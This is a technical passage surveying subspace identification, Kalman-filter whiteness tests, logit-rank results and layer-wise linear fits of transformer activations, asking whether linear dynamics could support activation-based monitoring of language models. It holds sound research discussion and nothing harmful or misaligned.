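$$\begin{bmatrix} 8 & 4 & 2 \\ 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \\ 0.25 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 8 & 4 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each row is half the one above, so the matrix has rank one, and a single number holds all the information in past readings that helps predict future ones. The column on the right-hand side holds $C$, $CA$ and $CA^2$, the effect of the present state on this reading and the next two. The row beside it holds the states. Dividing one entry of the column by the entry above it gives $A = 0.5$. The rotating example in the section on DMD has a state with two coordinates, so its readings 1, 0.9, 0.77, 0.621 give a Hankel matrix of rank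 two.

DMD would also have found 0.5, but noise in the readings biases its estimate. Suppose the hidden number follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$ and has variance 1, and each reading is $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where the measurement noise $v_t$ also has variance 1. The covariance of successive readings is 0.9 and the variance of a reading is 2, so DMD estimates a factor of $0.9/2 = 0.45$. That implies a half-life of 0.9 steps, when the true half-life is 6.6.

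Noise in one reading is unrelated to noise in any other, so it inflates the variance of a reading and leaves the covariances between different readings alone. Put two future readings ($y_t$ and $y_{t+1}$) in the rows, two past ones ($y_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-2}$) in the columns, and fill in the covariances:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0.81 & 0.729 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.81 \end{bmatrix}.$$

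This matrix again has rank one, and the ratio between successive entries in a column is 0.9, the correct value. Subspace identification extends this method to vectors and to systems with inputs.

### The algorithm

N4SID is the best-known version (its inventors meant the name to read like a licence plate, "enforce it"). *Non-asymptotic Error Analysis of Subspace Identification for Deterministic Systems* (2024) lays out the basic form, without noise, in five steps. Slightly rearranged, they are:

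1. Choose a number of lags $i$. For each time $t$, stack the $i$ readings before $t$ into one tall column and the $i$ readings from $t$ onwards into another. Side by side, the columns for all $t$ form the past and future block Hankel matrices $Y_p$ and $Y_f$. Do the same with the inputs to get $U_p$ and $U_f$.
2. Regress $Y_f$ on the past data ($U_p$ and $Y_p$) and the future inputs $U_f$ together, then keep only the part of the fit that belongs to the past data. Call it $O$. Geometrically, this is an oblique projection.
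3. Take the singular value decomposition of $O$. The number of non-zero singular values is the order $n$, and the corresponding left singular vectors, suitably scaled, give a tall matrix $\Gamma$.
4. Recover the states as $X_t = \Gamma^{+} O$, where $\Gamma^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Move the boundary between past and future along by one step and repeat to get $X_{t+1}$.
5. With the states known, find $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ by ordinary least squares from
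$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{t+1} \\ Y_t \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} X_t \\ U_t \end{bmatrix}.$$

To see why step 2 works, write out the future readings by applying the state-space equations repeatedly:

$$Y_f = \Gamma X + H U_f + \text{noise}, \qquad \Gamma = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{i-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $H$ collects the effects of inputs that arrive after the past ends. The regression averages out future noise because it is unrelated to past data. Future inputs are related to past data, so the regression has to include them, as in DMD with a known input. Step 2 then drops their part of the fit, leaving $\Gamma X$, whose rank cannot exceed $n$ because $\Gamma$ has $n$ columns and $X$ has $n$ rows. The decomposition recovers these two factors only up to a change of coordinates for the state, which the section on what the data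 determine explains.

Methods related to N4SID differ mostly in which factor they use and how they weight $O$ before decomposing it. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (Mercère, 2013) divides them into methods that recover the columns of $\Gamma$, such as MOESP, and methods that recover the states, such as N4SID and canonical variate analysis. Canonical variate analysis rescales the data so that the singular values become correlations between past and future. It is probably the safest choice for activations, because a few coordinates with very large values could otherwise dominate the fit.

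Delay-embedded DMD also stacks several past vectors, but it compresses the stack by keeping the directions in which the past varies most, whereas subspace identification keeps the directions that best predict the future. Delay-embedded DMD would therefore keep a large fluctuation that has no effect after one token, while subspace identification would discard it.

None of these steps needs iterative optimisation, which is a large part of the method's appeal. On noisy data, the simple version above is biased however long the recording is, but Van Overschee and De Moor give a longer version that removes the bias. Mercère adds that because subspace methods don't minimise any explicit measure of error, their statistical behaviour is much harder to analyse than that of maximum likelihood. A user therefore has little idea how accurate each entry of the estimated matrix is.

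The most important setting is the order. *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that the rank equals the order exactly when there is no noise and there are enough lags. Otherwise, one keeps the singular values above some threshold. *Spectral learning of Bernoulli linear dynamical systems models* (2023) describes the usual practice of building a Hankel matrix with many lags and using its singular values to pick a smaller size. This is easy if the values drop sharply, say from five large values to hundreds of tiny ones. If they decrease smoothly, the data don't determine a single order, and the user is choosing how much error to accept.

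### Innovations and the whiteness test

Once the matrices are known, a Kalman filter runs the model alongside the real system. It keeps an estimate $\hat x_t$ of the hidden state, predicts the next reading, and corrects the estimate by a multiple of the error:

$$e_t = y_t - C\hat x_t - D u_t, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + K e_t.$$

The error $e_t$ is the innovation, the part of the reading that the filter did not predict from earlier data. The gain matrix $K$ sets how much the innovation changes the state estimate. $K$ depends on the noise covariances, and should be small if the readings are mostly measurement noise and large if the state changes unpredictably.

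For the noisy example above, the best gain is 0.273, which gives innovations with a variance of 1.44. The prediction error would have a variance of 2 if we always predicted the average, and 1.60 if we used DMD's rule of multiplying the last reading by 0.45. The filter does better because it averages over many past readings, while DMD uses only the last one.

If the model is correct, the innovations are uncorrelated over time, or *white*. The filter's prediction is the best linear prediction from all earlier data, so its error, the innovation, cannot be correlated with any earlier reading. If it were, adding a small multiple of that reading would improve the prediction. Earlier innovations are weighted sums of earlier data, so the new innovation is uncorrelated with them too.

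We can therefore test the fitted model by running the filter on held-out text and computing the correlation between each innovation and the one $k$ steps before, for several values of $k$. If the $N$ innovations are white, about 95% of these correlations should fall within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{N}$, which is $\pm 0.062$ for 1,000 tokens. In the example, DMD's errors have a correlation of $-0.11$ at one step and $+0.15$ at two, after which the correlation shrinks by only a tenth per step. DMD fails the test, and the slow decay is a hint of the 0.9 that it missed.

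For language models, the test has an advantage over the residual check in the section on DMD, which cannot distinguish a spurious eigenvalue from an unpredictable next token. Each sampled token is a new random draw given the text so far. An ideal forecaster that used all of that text would still make errors, perhaps large ones, but they would be uncorrelated over time. Sampling randomness alone therefore cannot cause the fitted model to fail the test, and correlated errors mean that the model has missed something predictable.

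With vectors of 128 numbers there are 16,384 correlations at each lag, so about 800 will fall outside the band by chance. With 100,000 tokens the band narrows to $\pm 0.006$, which hardly any simplified model of real data will satisfy. The size of the correlations is therefore more informative than a pass or a fail. The test also detects only linear dependence, which matters below.

### No direct test on a transformer

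A limited search for papers since 2024 found none that applies subspace identification or fits a Kalman filter to a transformer's activations. The closest match, *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), trains a transformer on readings from synthetic linear systems and tests whether the transformer's predictions come to match those of a Kalman filter. It uses linear systems to generate the data but doesn't fit one to the transformer's activations.

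An ordinary laptop can handle the computation. With ten lags, and activations and embeddings both projected to 128 dimensions, the future block has 1,280 rows and the past block 2,560. The assumptions are more of a concern. *N2SID* (2015), a variant of the method, requires signals whose statistics stay the same over time and inputs that vary enough to excite every part of the system. Token embeddings probably vary enough, but the statistics of a text change as it moves from a question to a derivation to an apology. Generation also feeds the model's output back in as its next input, and Mercère warns that the standard regressions give biased estimates under feedback.

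### A Hankel matrix for a language model

The rank idea carries over to language models more directly if one looks at output probabilities instead of activations. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, build a matrix with one row for each *history*, a piece of text that serves as the prompt, and one group of columns for each *future*, a piece of text that might come next. The entry for history $h$, future $f$ and token $z$ is

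$$L(h; f, z) = \log P(z \mid h\,f) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z' \in V} \log P(z' \mid h\,f),$$

where $h\,f$ is the history followed by the future and $V$ is the vocabulary. This is the model's score, or logit, for $z$, shifted so that the scores for all tokens average zero. A full row contains everything one needs in order to sample continuations of that history. If the matrix has rank $d$, then $d$ numbers per history are enough to determine all of its continuations, and those numbers are a hidden state in the same sense as above.

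With a language model, the experimenter can attach any future to any history and read off the model's scores, whereas in recorded data each past has exactly one future. For instance, a sentence about an airfield can follow a prompt about a plague. This is more like the glass factory, where the engineers chose the inputs, than like passive monitoring.

The final layer computes the scores as a linear function of one vector, so with an empty future the matrix's rank cannot exceed that vector's length. This bound does not carry over to longer futures. Suppose the scores after any text $s$ are a fixed vector times a number $c(s)$, so that the one-step matrix has rank one. Split each text into two halves and arrange the numbers $c(s)$ in a table, with first halves as rows and second halves as columns. The entries can be any numbers, so the table's rank can be as large as the number of possible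 half-texts. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) also note in the seminar slides *ReFoRM Reading Group* that transformers need not have low rank in the worst case. Whether trained models have low rank is an empirical question.

### How low is the rank?

Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, each a snippet of at most 200 characters. The full matrix would have about $10^{13}$ entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, all small open models by current standards.

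In every trained model tested, the $j$-th singular value falls roughly as $j^{-\alpha}$. In the conference version, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) give $\alpha$ as 0.536 for OLMo-7b, 0.561 for OLMo-1b, 0.563 for Mamba, 0.565 for Gemma and 0.573 for Llama. For OLMo-1b before training, it is 0.374. Mamba is a state-space model, not a transformer, so the pattern seems to come from learning language more than from the architecture. The pattern appears early in training.

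The rank needed for a given relative error stays constant as the matrix grows if the exponent is above 0.5, but must grow in proportion to the matrix if the exponent is below 0.5. Golowich and colleagues find nearly the same exponent in matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries, and they expect the pattern to hold for the complete matrix of all possible texts.

A constant rank can still be very large. For very large matrices with $\alpha > 0.5$, the relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation falls as $r^{0.5-\alpha}$. At OLMo-1b's exponent that is $r^{-0.061}$, so halving the error takes about 86,000 times the rank. The exponents are also close to the 0.5 threshold, and Golowich and colleagues remark that the fitted values tend to drop slightly as the matrices get bigger. The singular values show no sharp drop either. A language model seems to have a hidden state in the sense that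 a few numbers capture a fair amount and more numbers capture steadily more, but no order gives a complete state.

### Generating text from other prompts

The generation experiment is better evidence that the linear structure is real. If the matrix has low rank, the row for a target prompt is approximately a weighted sum of the rows for other histories. Golowich and colleagues fitted these weights for 50 target prompts with OLMo-1b, using 40,000 other histories and 10,000 futures. They then generated 15 tokens at a time without running the model on the target. To choose each token, they appended the text generated so far to each of the other histories, took the weighted sum of the model's scores, and sampled from the result.

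They measured the gap from the real model by summing the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree, over the 15 tokens. In a harder version, they scrambled the tokens of the other histories and of the futures, so the weighted sum ran over nonsense text.

| Source of the next-token distribution | Real histories | Scrambled histories |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted on many futures | 2.85 | 4.95 |
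| Weights fitted on the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b with only the last five tokens visible | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier training checkpoint of OLMo-1b | 6.46 | 6.55 |

An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a fairly hard baseline to beat. Weights fitted on the next token did poorly, which shows that the result depends on structure over longer futures. Weights fitted on nonsense still carried over to real continuations, so they reflect something about the histories and not just the choice of futures.

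This doesn't show that the state is small, though. The weighted sum runs over as many as 40,000 histories, and the language model still does the updating by processing the new text after each one. Fitting the weights also required running the model on the target prompt beforehand.

### A different matrix for every token

What kind of system has a logit matrix of low rank? Golowich and colleagues prove that it is exactly an *input-switched affine network*, or ISAN, whose matrices may also vary with position. In such a network the state $x_t$ evolves as

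$$x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}, \qquad P(z_{t+1} = \cdot) = \mathrm{softmax}(R_{t+1} x_t).$$

Each token $z$ has its own matrix $A_{z,t}$, and a readout matrix $R_{t+1}$ turns the state into scores for the next token. A language model on texts of fixed length can take this form with a $d$-dimensional state if and only if its logit matrix has rank at most $d$ at every position where the text can be split.

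One direction of the proof follows from matrix multiplication. Let $x_h$ be the state after history $h$. To score a future $f$, we multiply $x_h$ by one matrix per token and then by the readout, so the scores are $M_f x_h$, where $M_f$ depends only on $f$. The logit matrix therefore factors into a matrix built from the $M_f$ and a matrix built from the states $x_h$, so its rank is at most the state dimension $d$.

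The other direction resembles subspace identification. It uses $d$ histories of length $t-1$ whose rows span the rows of all histories of that length, and $d$ histories of length $t$ that do the same for theirs. Appending token $z$ to each shorter history gives a history of length $t$, so its row is a weighted sum of the rows in the second set. These weights form $A_{z,t}$. Golowich and colleagues can also remove the dependence on position, but this makes the state $T$ times as large for texts of $T$ tokens.

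*Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the ISAN, a language model designed to be interpretable. The model read Wikipedia text one character at a time and kept a state of 216 numbers, which it updated using a separate matrix and offset for each of the 27 possible characters. Its loss was 1.58 bits per character, compared with 1.59 for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, with a similar number of parameters. Because every update is linear, the prediction splits exactly into contributions from earlier characters. For example, after "annual reve", the letters "reve" alone favour "reverse", but the contribution from "annual" changes the prediction to "revenue".

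They also trained a version with one fixed matrix for all characters, in which each character only adds its own vector to the state, as in $Ax_t + Bu_t$. Its loss was 3.1 bits per character at any size, barely better than the 3.3 of a simple model that treats each earlier character as independent evidence. Replacing the linear readout with a nonlinear one lowered the loss to 2.15, still far above 1.58. This is the most direct evidence available on fixed versus switched matrices, and it strongly favours switched ones, although it comes from predicting characters, not activations.

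Switching scales poorly to a realistic vocabulary. When Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as tokens, for a vocabulary of 729, the LSTM outperformed the ISAN, with 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55. With 100,000 tokens and a state of 216 numbers, the matrices alone would hold 4.7 billion parameters. Linear updates can still allow exact memory. Golowich and colleagues construct an ISAN with position-dependent matrices that repeats a random string of $n$ bits with arbitrarily high reliability, using a state of $n+1$ numbers.

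### Learning the state from a model's outputs

Golowich, Liu and Shetty turned the equivalence into a learning guarantee in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025). Their algorithm can query the language model for its next-token scores after any text. If the logit matrix is close enough to rank $d$, the algorithm builds a model that produces nearly the same distribution over texts, in time polynomial in $d$, the vocabulary size and the text length.

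For the approximation to be close enough, the proof needs its error to fall as a high power of $1/d$, where $d$ is the rank. But on OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, Golowich and colleagues measured an error that falls as about $d^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes roughly 1,000 times the rank. Mehrotra and colleagues make the same objection to the theorem. A simplified version of the algorithm does generate text when run on an eight-million-parameter model of children's stories. One sample about a baby bear continues: "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". This required a state of 4,000 numbers, far longer than the internal vectors of a model that size can be.

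The guarantee requires the ability to query the model. For example, suppose each text is a string of random bits followed by one last bit, which usually gives the parity of a secret subset of the earlier bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). The logit rank is at most two, because only the running parity matters for predicting what comes next. Yet cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret subset from samples alone.

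### Why this does not justify one matrix on the residual stream

The parity example also shows that a fixed matrix can miss a state even when every update is linear. Suppose the secret subset is all the bits, and write the running parity as $s = 1$ or $s = -1$. A 0 bit multiplies $s$ by 1 and a 1 bit multiplies it by $-1$, so each update is linear and $s$ never fades. But the two multipliers are equally common, so a single multiplier fitted to all the steps would be their average, 0, which wrongly implies that the state vanishes after one step. Subspace identification also fails if only the bits are recorded. Any two bits are uncorrelated, so the Hankel matrix of covariances between past and future is zero and the method finds no state. The whiteness test then passes, because the dependence is not linear.

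In natural text, unlike in the parity puzzle, averaging over tokens will usually preserve some information. Many tokens probably change the state in similar ways, and a slowly changing quantity such as the topic may persist through almost any token. One matrix could then track that quantity well enough. The low-rank results are consistent with this possibility but don't imply it.

They also leave open where the state is in the model. Golowich and colleagues use only output scores, so their state summarizes what the model would predict after many continuations. It need not be a linear function of the residual stream vector at any one layer. One could check this by collecting a model's scores after a fixed set of futures and regressing them on a middle layer's vector at the end of each history. If the regression predicted the scores well on new histories, a monitor could read an approximate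 state directly from the activations. The monitor would still need either one matrix per token to update that state or a way to group tokens that have similar effects on it.

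## How well does one linear map predict the next layer, and does that carry over to the next token?

Most published tests of linear prediction inside transformers predict across layers rather than across tokens. One matrix predicts the next layer's vector accurately, though largely because each layer changes its input only a little. No published paper appears to report the error for predicting the next token's vector in the same way. A "step" means one layer until the discussion returns to tokens.

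### One matrix for every layer

The most direct test is in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, by Kayal and Dashti. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and ran them through seven open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each subject, they used DMD to fit one rank-100 matrix to all the layer-to-layer steps in its questions. They then predicted each layer's vector from the true vector one layer below and measured the error relative to the vector's length.

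On Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, the average relative error was 0.184. Kayal and Dashti define the variance explained as one minus the squared error:

| Step in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embeddings to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |
| Average over all steps | 0.91 |

A negative value means that the prediction is worse than a vector of zeros. The first step is so poor because a matrix that suits thirty similar middle layers can't also suit the one where the network turns bare embeddings into something quite different. The other six models have the same profile, with medians between 0.987 and 0.998. (The errors seem to come from the same questions as the fit, so errors on new questions could be somewhat higher.)

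They also tried kernel DMD on five subjects, to see whether a nonlinear model would do better. Its best error over ten settings was 0.64 and its worst was 11.83, against 0.190 for the linear fit. The kernel method must have failed, because even its best error is much worse than the 0.245 from predicting no change at all. Its poor result is therefore not evidence that the layers are nearly linear.

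### How much of this is copying?

The persistence baseline predicts no change. It does well across layers because the skip connection carries the old vector forward and the layer only adds to it. If the addition is a tenth as long as the resulting vector, copying the old vector has a relative error of 0.1 and explains 0.99 of the variance. A linear map can therefore score 0.99 without having learned anything about what the layer does.

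On the five subjects, copying has an error of 0.245 and DMD has 0.190. Squaring these gives 0.060 and 0.036, so copying explains 94.0% and DMD 96.4%. A more informative score measures the fitted error against the error from copying:

$$1 - \frac{\|y - Ax\|^2}{\|y - x\|^2} \approx 1 - \frac{0.036}{0.060} = 0.40.$$

DMD therefore removes about 40% of the squared error that copying leaves, which is a real improvement but far below 0.99. The calculation is rough because squaring an average error isn't the same as averaging squared errors. For example, squaring the average error of 0.184 over all 57 subjects would give 0.97 explained, but the true average is 0.91. Kayal and Dashti give the copying error only as an average over layers, so we can't tell how much of the 0.99 in the middle layers comes from copying.

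Their score also doesn't subtract the mean. If 95% of the squared length of a typical vector came from a component that is the same for every text, always predicting that component would score 0.95 without using the input.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, avoids both problems by predicting the change from one layer to the next, so that copying the input doesn't improve the score, and by testing on held-out tokens. Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles through Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers. For each of about 25,000 vocabulary tokens, Quemy averaged the vectors at all positions where that token came next, then fitted a separate affine map (a matrix plus an offset) for each layer. These maps explained between 57% and 91% of the variance of the change, depending on the layer. A nonlinear map added only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

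Averaging hides much of the effect of context, though. On 64,000 individual vectors, which are what a monitor would read, the median share that needed a nonlinear map was 17% across layers, compared with about 3% for the averages. A linear map for each layer is still a good approximation for both.

Quemy also found that projecting activations to fewer dimensions before fitting can make the layers look more nonlinear than they are. With 16 dimensions, a quadratic map beat the affine map at every layer, explaining a median of 83% against 69%. Quemy then built an artificial process that was exactly affine in all 768 dimensions and applied the same projection. This reproduced 88% of the quadratic map's advantage, which suggests that most of the apparent nonlinearity came from the projection.

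### Topic fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti fit a separate matrix for each subject to compare subjects. They rank each matrix's modes by how much each mode contributes to the recorded vectors and keep the top 50. The subspace these modes span is the subject's fingerprint, and two fingerprints are close if the angles between them are small.

The fingerprints are reproducible. Kayal and Dashti randomly split each subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint from each half. In Qwen2.5-3B, a fingerprint's closest match among the 57 from the other halves came from the same subject 97% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Across the seven models, this rate ranged from 93% to 100%.

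They also reflect subject matter. MMLU sorts its subjects into four broad categories, and a subject's nearest neighbour was in the same category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all have machine learning among their nearest neighbours, possibly because the model applies similar quantitative reasoning to all of them.

It's less clear that the fingerprints capture anything about dynamics. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge not comparing them with static summaries, such as a subject's average vector or the main directions in which its vectors vary. One of their results suggests that a static summary would do about as well. Using all 100 modes instead of 50 gave the same 72%. All 100 modes together span every direction that the fitted matrix can output, whatever its eigenvalues are, so a fingerprint made from all of them contains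 no information about which patterns grow, decay or rotate. Since neighbouring layers have similar vectors, such a fingerprint is probably close to the space that the subject's vectors occupy.

### From one step to many

Kayal and Dashti start each prediction from the true vector, so their errors never accumulate. A warning several steps ahead would require feeding each prediction back in as the next input, and the resulting predictions can be poor even when one-step predictions are as good as possible.

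*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives an example with a single number that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, after which random noise with variance 1 is added. The best forecast multiplies the current value by 0.9 once for each step ahead. Its mean squared error is 1 after one step, 4.29 after eight and 5.08 after sixteen. The number's variance is 5.26, so the forecast explains 81% of the variance at one step, 19% at eight and 3% at sixteen. A better fit would not reduce these errors, because they come entirely from noise added after the forecast is made.

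An imperfect matrix adds errors of its own. Suppose each one-step error has a typical size of $\varepsilon$, and the fitted map stretches the distance between two vectors by at most a factor $L$. Hong shows that the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

If $L$ is below 1, this bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. If $L = 1$, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. One-step errors in the middle layers of Kayal and Dashti's models are about 5% to 15%. With 10% errors and $L = 1$, thirty steps could produce an error three times as long as the vector if the errors all point in the same direction, or about 55% of its length if they are unrelated.

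Quemy used a fitted model to simulate how token vectors change across the layers of Pythia-160M. Each simulated token started from its true vector at the bottom of the network, and the model then predicted twelve steps in 16 dimensions, adding random noise of the fitted size at each step. The simulated tokens ended up too close together, with about half the true spread in the middle of the network and a quarter after the last step. Chaining the linear maps instead inflated the spread to 1.7 times the true spread.

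This seems to happen because a token's one-step errors are correlated from layer to layer. When each simulated token received the actual sequence of errors from one real token, instead of fresh noise, the spread stayed between 0.93 and 1.19 times the true value until the final step. The whiteness test from the previous section can detect this kind of failure, which a one-step score misses.

Large prediction errors can also be harmless. In another of Hong's examples, part of the vector drifts at random in directions that have no effect on the output scores, so the squared forecast error grows with every step while the next-token predictions stay perfect. A monitor that sums errors over all directions would count this drift in full.

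### How a layer responds to a push

A fitted matrix only summarises correlations, so calculating how a small change to a layer's input affects its output requires the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

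In Llama, early layers mostly rotate a small change in their input, while late layers come closer to simply stretching it. The skip connection contributes an identity matrix to each Jacobian. Subtracting it leaves a remainder 96% as large as the whole Jacobian in early layers and 52% as large in late ones. So copying the current vector may predict the next one well but poorly describe how the layer responds to a small change in its input.

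The product of the layers' Jacobians shows how a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. Fernando and Guitchounts measure its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect. In Llama, the effective rank is 436 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 for the whole stack, out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, the effective rank for the whole stack is 326 before training and about 42 after, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

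The narrowing depends heavily on the Jacobians being *non-normal*, which means that their eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Eigenvalues don't show this, and when a matrix is non-normal, a push can grow for a while even if every eigenvalue is below 1. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Llama Jacobian and left its eigenvalues unchanged, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. This is a reason not to judge stability from the eigenvalues of a fitted matrix alone.

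Another headline result is that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which Fernando and Guitchounts read as evidence of rotation at every depth. I am less impressed by this one, because a matrix of independent random numbers with 4,096 rows has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

Fernando and Guitchounts also passed each vector through a layer on its own, as if the text were one token long. Their Jacobians are exact only for that artificial case and leave out attention to earlier tokens.

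In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) do include the earlier words. They hold the vectors at earlier positions at their real values and compute how the last token's vector responds at each layer. This loses no accuracy, because earlier positions never depend on the last one. They then compress each layer's response to 32 dimensions. The resulting model predicts how much pushing the last token's vector at any layer along a direction associated with a concept, such as toxicity or positive sentiment, will change the final layer's reading of that concept.

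The predictions were tested by pushing the activations of three sizes of GPT-2 on separate prompts from ten classification tasks. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects across layers was 0.77 for the small model, 0.81 for the medium one and 0.995 for the large one. Pushing equally at every layer generally took two to five times as much energy as using the linear model to divide the push among layers for the same effect.

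A derivative accurately predicts the effect of a small enough push, so local linearity is unsurprising. The more interesting findings are that 32 dimensions are enough and that the average response on one set of prompts carries over to others. But each prompt has its own matrices, the correlation measures the shape of the response and not its size, and the trend with scale comes from three old models in one family. Nettasinghe and Joseph call the model local and not a global law.

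### Predicting failed training runs

In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use layer-wise fits as a warning signal for failed training runs rather than unsafe behavior. They try to predict which runs will diverge, meaning that the loss or the gradients blow up. Before training starts, they pass data through the network once and use DMD to fit a matrix for each layer. Their risk score is the fraction of eigenvalues with a magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05. Patterns with these eigenvalues barely fade from layer to layer, so disturbances can persist.

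The reported AUROC is 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen run that diverges has a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run that doesn't. The best baseline, a count of loss spikes over the first 500 training steps, reached 0.758.

The comparison leaves out a much simpler predictor, the absence of normalisation layers, which are standard components that keep activations at a reasonable scale. Of the 214 runs, 84 used networks without these layers, and all 81 runs that diverged were among them. Predicting divergence whenever the layers are absent would therefore give an AUROC of 0.989 without fitting anything. The fitted score also can't be used directly as a probability, because its calibration error is 0.283. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call it a risk score and use a separate calibrator when they need probabilities.

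Their intervention is stronger evidence that the eigenvalues matter. They added a training penalty that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and too large a share near 1. In 24 runs without normalisation at high learning rates, the penalty reduced the number that diverged from 16 to 3. With other penalties that required about the same amount of computation, 11 to 13 diverged. The sample is small, and training stability is very different from the safety of what a finished model writes.

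Kim and colleagues also compare the fit with copying in trained models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the linear fit's error is 0.45 times the size of the layer's update in early layers and 0.72 times in late ones, so the fit explains about 80% of the squared update early on and 48% later. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures because they come from at most eight distinct prompts of up to 64 tokens, which give at most 512 distinct vectors in 4,096 dimensions. An unrestricted matrix could fit so few vectors almost perfectly, so the errors probably reflect how many directions the fit kept.

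### Why this does not settle the question for tokens

In a transformer, no skip connection links one token position to the next, so neighbouring vectors resemble each other only as far as they share context. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model in which additions accumulate from token to token instead of from layer to layer, which would build in persistence across tokens.

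Because positions lack this link and each token also brings new information, a linear model of token steps has different baselines to beat. Take a single coordinate with variance 1 around its mean and a correlation of $r$ between successive tokens. Always predicting the mean gives a squared error of 1, copying gives $2(1-r)$, and the best linear rule gives $1-r^2$:

| Correlation $r$ | Predict the mean | Copy the last value | Best linear rule |
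|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

When the correlation is high, as between neighbouring layers, copying is hard to beat. With no correlation, the linear rule has half the error of copying even though it only predicts the mean. A token-level model therefore has to beat both copying and the mean. If the model also receives the new token as an input, it should beat the average activation for that token as well. Otherwise, all of its predictive accuracy could come from the $Bu_t$ term and none from $A$.

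### The closest token-level results

None of the closest published experiments reports these comparisons. *DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) fits a matrix from each token's vector to the next token's, using the output of one layer's feed-forward network. It uses the matrix's modes to rank the important words in a text, and evaluates only that ranking. The one-step prediction error on the fitted text would mean little anyway, because the inputs have at most 100 tokens and the vectors have thousands of numbers. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) computes one-step errors on embeddings of the output tokens, and uses them to classify text with two competing models. Other work models steps from one sentence to the next.

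*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether activations keep moving in the same direction. For each word in a set of stories, Barenholtz fitted a straight line through GPT-2's vectors for the previous three words and extended it by one word to predict the next vector. The extrapolation error is the distance between the predicted and actual vectors. Barenholtz reports how well this error predicts human reading times, but not how it compares with the error from using the previous word's vector as the prediction.

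However, the fitted line is somewhat aligned with the next movement. At layer 6, the absolute cosine between them averages 0.44, where 1 would mean they are parallel. It falls to 0.10 one word later. Barenholtz compares these values with 0.029, the average for two random directions, and concludes that the activations have some continuity over a very short range.

But 0.029 is the wrong comparison, because the line and the next movement share a vector. The slope of a line through three vectors is $(h_3 - h_1)/2$, and the next movement is $h_4 - h_3$. Because $h_3$ enters these with opposite signs, their cosine would be about $-0.5$ if all four vectors were independent random draws, or 0.5 in absolute value. For a line through five words, the same calculation gives 0.45, and the measured value is 0.39. Both measured values are slightly below what independent vectors would produce. The drop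 one word later is also expected, because the line and the movement then share no vector.

So the result may only reflect that an unusual vector tends to be followed by a more typical one, without any momentum. If the vectors were independent, extending the line would have a squared error of 3.3 times the variance, compared with 2 times for copying and 1 times for predicting the mean. The sign of the cosine would help settle this, but the published averages omit it.

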